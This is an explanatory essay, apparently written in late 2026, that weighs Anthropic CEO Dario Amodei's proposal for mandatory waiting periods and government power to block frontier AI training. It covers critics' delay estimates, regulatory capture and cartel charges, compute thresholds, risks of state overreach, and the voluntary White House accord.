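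Lifland's estimate generously assumes that the wait would apply to every small improvement. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps. Congress or an agency would have to define "significantly", and companies would have a reason to stay just below the line, as Nvidia did with its H20 chip.

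Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models as an experiment and has put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up. He thinks the six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime.

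In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds Anthropic's offer hopelessly inadequate. He compares it to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and an extremely dangerous AI. Even if every wait added its full length to the schedule, six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, and six of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540. The real delay would probably be shorter, since researchers could use older models while they waited.

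Lifland favors pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. Amodei rejects a pause because he fears authoritarian governments would build the strongest AI first, and because he thinks developers can make AI safe. They disagree mostly about how hard alignment is, which a rule about waiting periods can't settle.

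### Is this regulatory capture?

In September, the White House adviser David Sacks asked why companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). The same month, he told CBS News that the fears were "becoming a panic". He later called the November plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

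Strictly speaking, regulatory capture means that a regulator serves the industry it is meant to control. People also use the term for rules that established companies seek in order to keep others out. This second charge holds only if the leading companies want the rule, the rule burdens challengers more, and exempting small companies would not solve the problem. Even if all three are true, that may not be a good enough reason to reject the rule.

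The leading companies clearly want some regulation. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei each published a plan in July that included independent testing and a US-led body, but that they disagreed about the government's role. OpenAI's November proposal names no enforcer, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic for Amodei's proposal. So there is good evidence of a common campaign for outside testing, but weak evidence of one for the power to block training, which would change the market most.

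Amodei also wants to keep two constraints that a company seeking a comfortable arrangement with one friendly regulator would probably want removed. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wants states to remain free in most areas to pass stricter laws than Congress, and he says that obeying the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits if it fails to take reasonable care. However, he risks little by making generous proposals while Congress is unlikely to pass them.

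The measures would burden different companies. The waiting period would mainly burden the leaders, because a company that is catching up doesn't have a model significantly better than everyone else's, and it could even help challengers. The blocking power is more likely to hurt challengers, because delay costs a new company more. Suppose a startup has raised $2 billion and rents chips for $100 million a month. If an agency takes three months to approve its training run, the startup loses $300 million, or 15% of its money. During the same delay, an established company could use its idle chips to serve paying customers.

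The strongest argument against the plan is that its security requirement would be hardest on developers of open models. If a model may pass a capability threshold only when its developer can keep the weights secure, nobody can publish that model's weights. This might be justified for a model that could help kill millions of people, but it would leave the market for models above the threshold to closed developers, including Anthropic.

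Investors did not seem to expect the plan to hurt Anthropic. The company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei published the plan, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026). Investors may have expected the rules to help the company, or thought Congress wouldn't pass them.

A separate charge is that the companies want to form a cartel. Amodei wrote in September that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output, which could let them raise prices or save money at their customers' expense. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) told the companies to stop pretending the government had to suspend antitrust law for them.

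The concern that pacing would entrench a few firms would be serious if the companies set the pace themselves in private. A joint slowdown could save them billions in training costs and preserve their market positions, even if it made nobody safer. The concern is less serious if a public agency sets the limits and the companies must use the extra time for tests that outsiders can check.

Part of the answer to Sacks's question about permission is that a company can slow down alone, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done to a small extent, but can't safely make a binding agreement with its rivals to do so. Anthropic's own period is 14 days, but it wants 60 to 90 for everyone, which gives some idea of how much it thinks it can slow down alone.

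### Would exempting small companies help?

Altman's 2023 proposal covered only AI above a certain capability level, and later laws used compute and revenue thresholds to exempt small companies. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* considers compute thresholds imperfect but among the best tools available. The essay *Ninety-five theses on AI* argues that using them to require testing and disclosure from the leading developers is as light-touch as regulation gets.

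Thresholds protect a startup that builds a tutoring program or fine-tunes someone else's model, but not one that wants to compete with OpenAI, because it has to cross the threshold to do so. Yet that is the kind of company that could reduce concentration at the frontier. A revenue threshold would protect it for longer, no matter how dangerous its models were.

The ordinary costs of testing probably wouldn't stop a serious challenger, because they are small next to the cost of a frontier training run. An agency's delays and its freedom to refuse approval matter more. A law could limit both by giving the agency a deadline and requiring it to publish its standards and apply the same tests to a newcomer as to Anthropic.

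### Does Anthropic's interest make it wrong?

A company can profit from a rule that also protects the public. The company's interest is a good reason to distrust claims outsiders can't check, such as its account of what its unreleased models can do, but a much weaker reason to dismiss the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened at a competitor and left evidence others could examine.

Most of the critics who want stronger rules don't sell AI models. Lifland, Häggström and Mowshowitz all think the danger is real, and they criticise Anthropic for doing too little about it. They may be wrong, but a plot to protect Anthropic's market share would hardly explain their views. Sacks also has financial interests in technology, so rejecting arguments solely because of such interests would mean rejecting his too.

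The companies' interest matters most in the details of regulation. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) argues that AI needs regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI shouldn't design it. Legislators could accept Amodei's evidence of danger while letting others decide how to define a threshold, who may test models and when a developer may publish a model's weights.

### Would the government become too powerful?

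Even a regulator that no company had captured could abuse the power to block training, for example by delaying a model because its developer had criticised the president. The June order against Anthropic raised the same worry, and the power to block training would let officials act even earlier.

Amodei's answer is a defined administrative process. Lifland doubts this can remove the problem, because the science of assessing AI risks is so immature that officials will have to make disputed judgements. He would still give the government the power, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interests against their own.

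Without regulation, the leading developers would hold a great deal of power. A company may use a model internally for months before anyone outside learns what it can do. If the model speeds up the company's research, the company could get far ahead of its competitors and the government. Evaluators embedded in the company would make such a lead harder to hide, and could look for signs that an executive was training a model to serve him personally.

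A rule that only blocked releases could make concentration of power worse, because the public would have no access to a blocked model while its developer kept using it. Amodei's plan avoids this by also covering internal use and training, but those are the provisions that give the state the most power.

Choosing the evaluators involves a similar tradeoff. Evaluators who depend on the company for their next contract may go easy on it, while government employees would let the state directly see every frontier developer's secrets. In his September essay, Amodei suggested independent groups such as METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. A law could have a public fund pay them, let them report to both the agency and Congress, and require the agency to defend any long block in court. That would spread power more widely but slow decisions in an emergency.

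### What Washington has done

Neither President Trump nor Congress rushed to act on the September appeals, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Instead, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September that calls for internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

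Amodei welcomed the accord because it called for steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But a voluntary accord gives no agency the power to stop a training run, and it does little to ease the fear of losing ground to a rival that breaks its promises. The White House was considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal AI legislation had largely stalled by the end of November. Parekh reported that Senate Democrats were preparing a comprehensive AI bill for the new Congress, though Trump could veto it. As of early December 2026, no federal law required a company to get a licence before training a frontier model, or to wait before using one to build the next.
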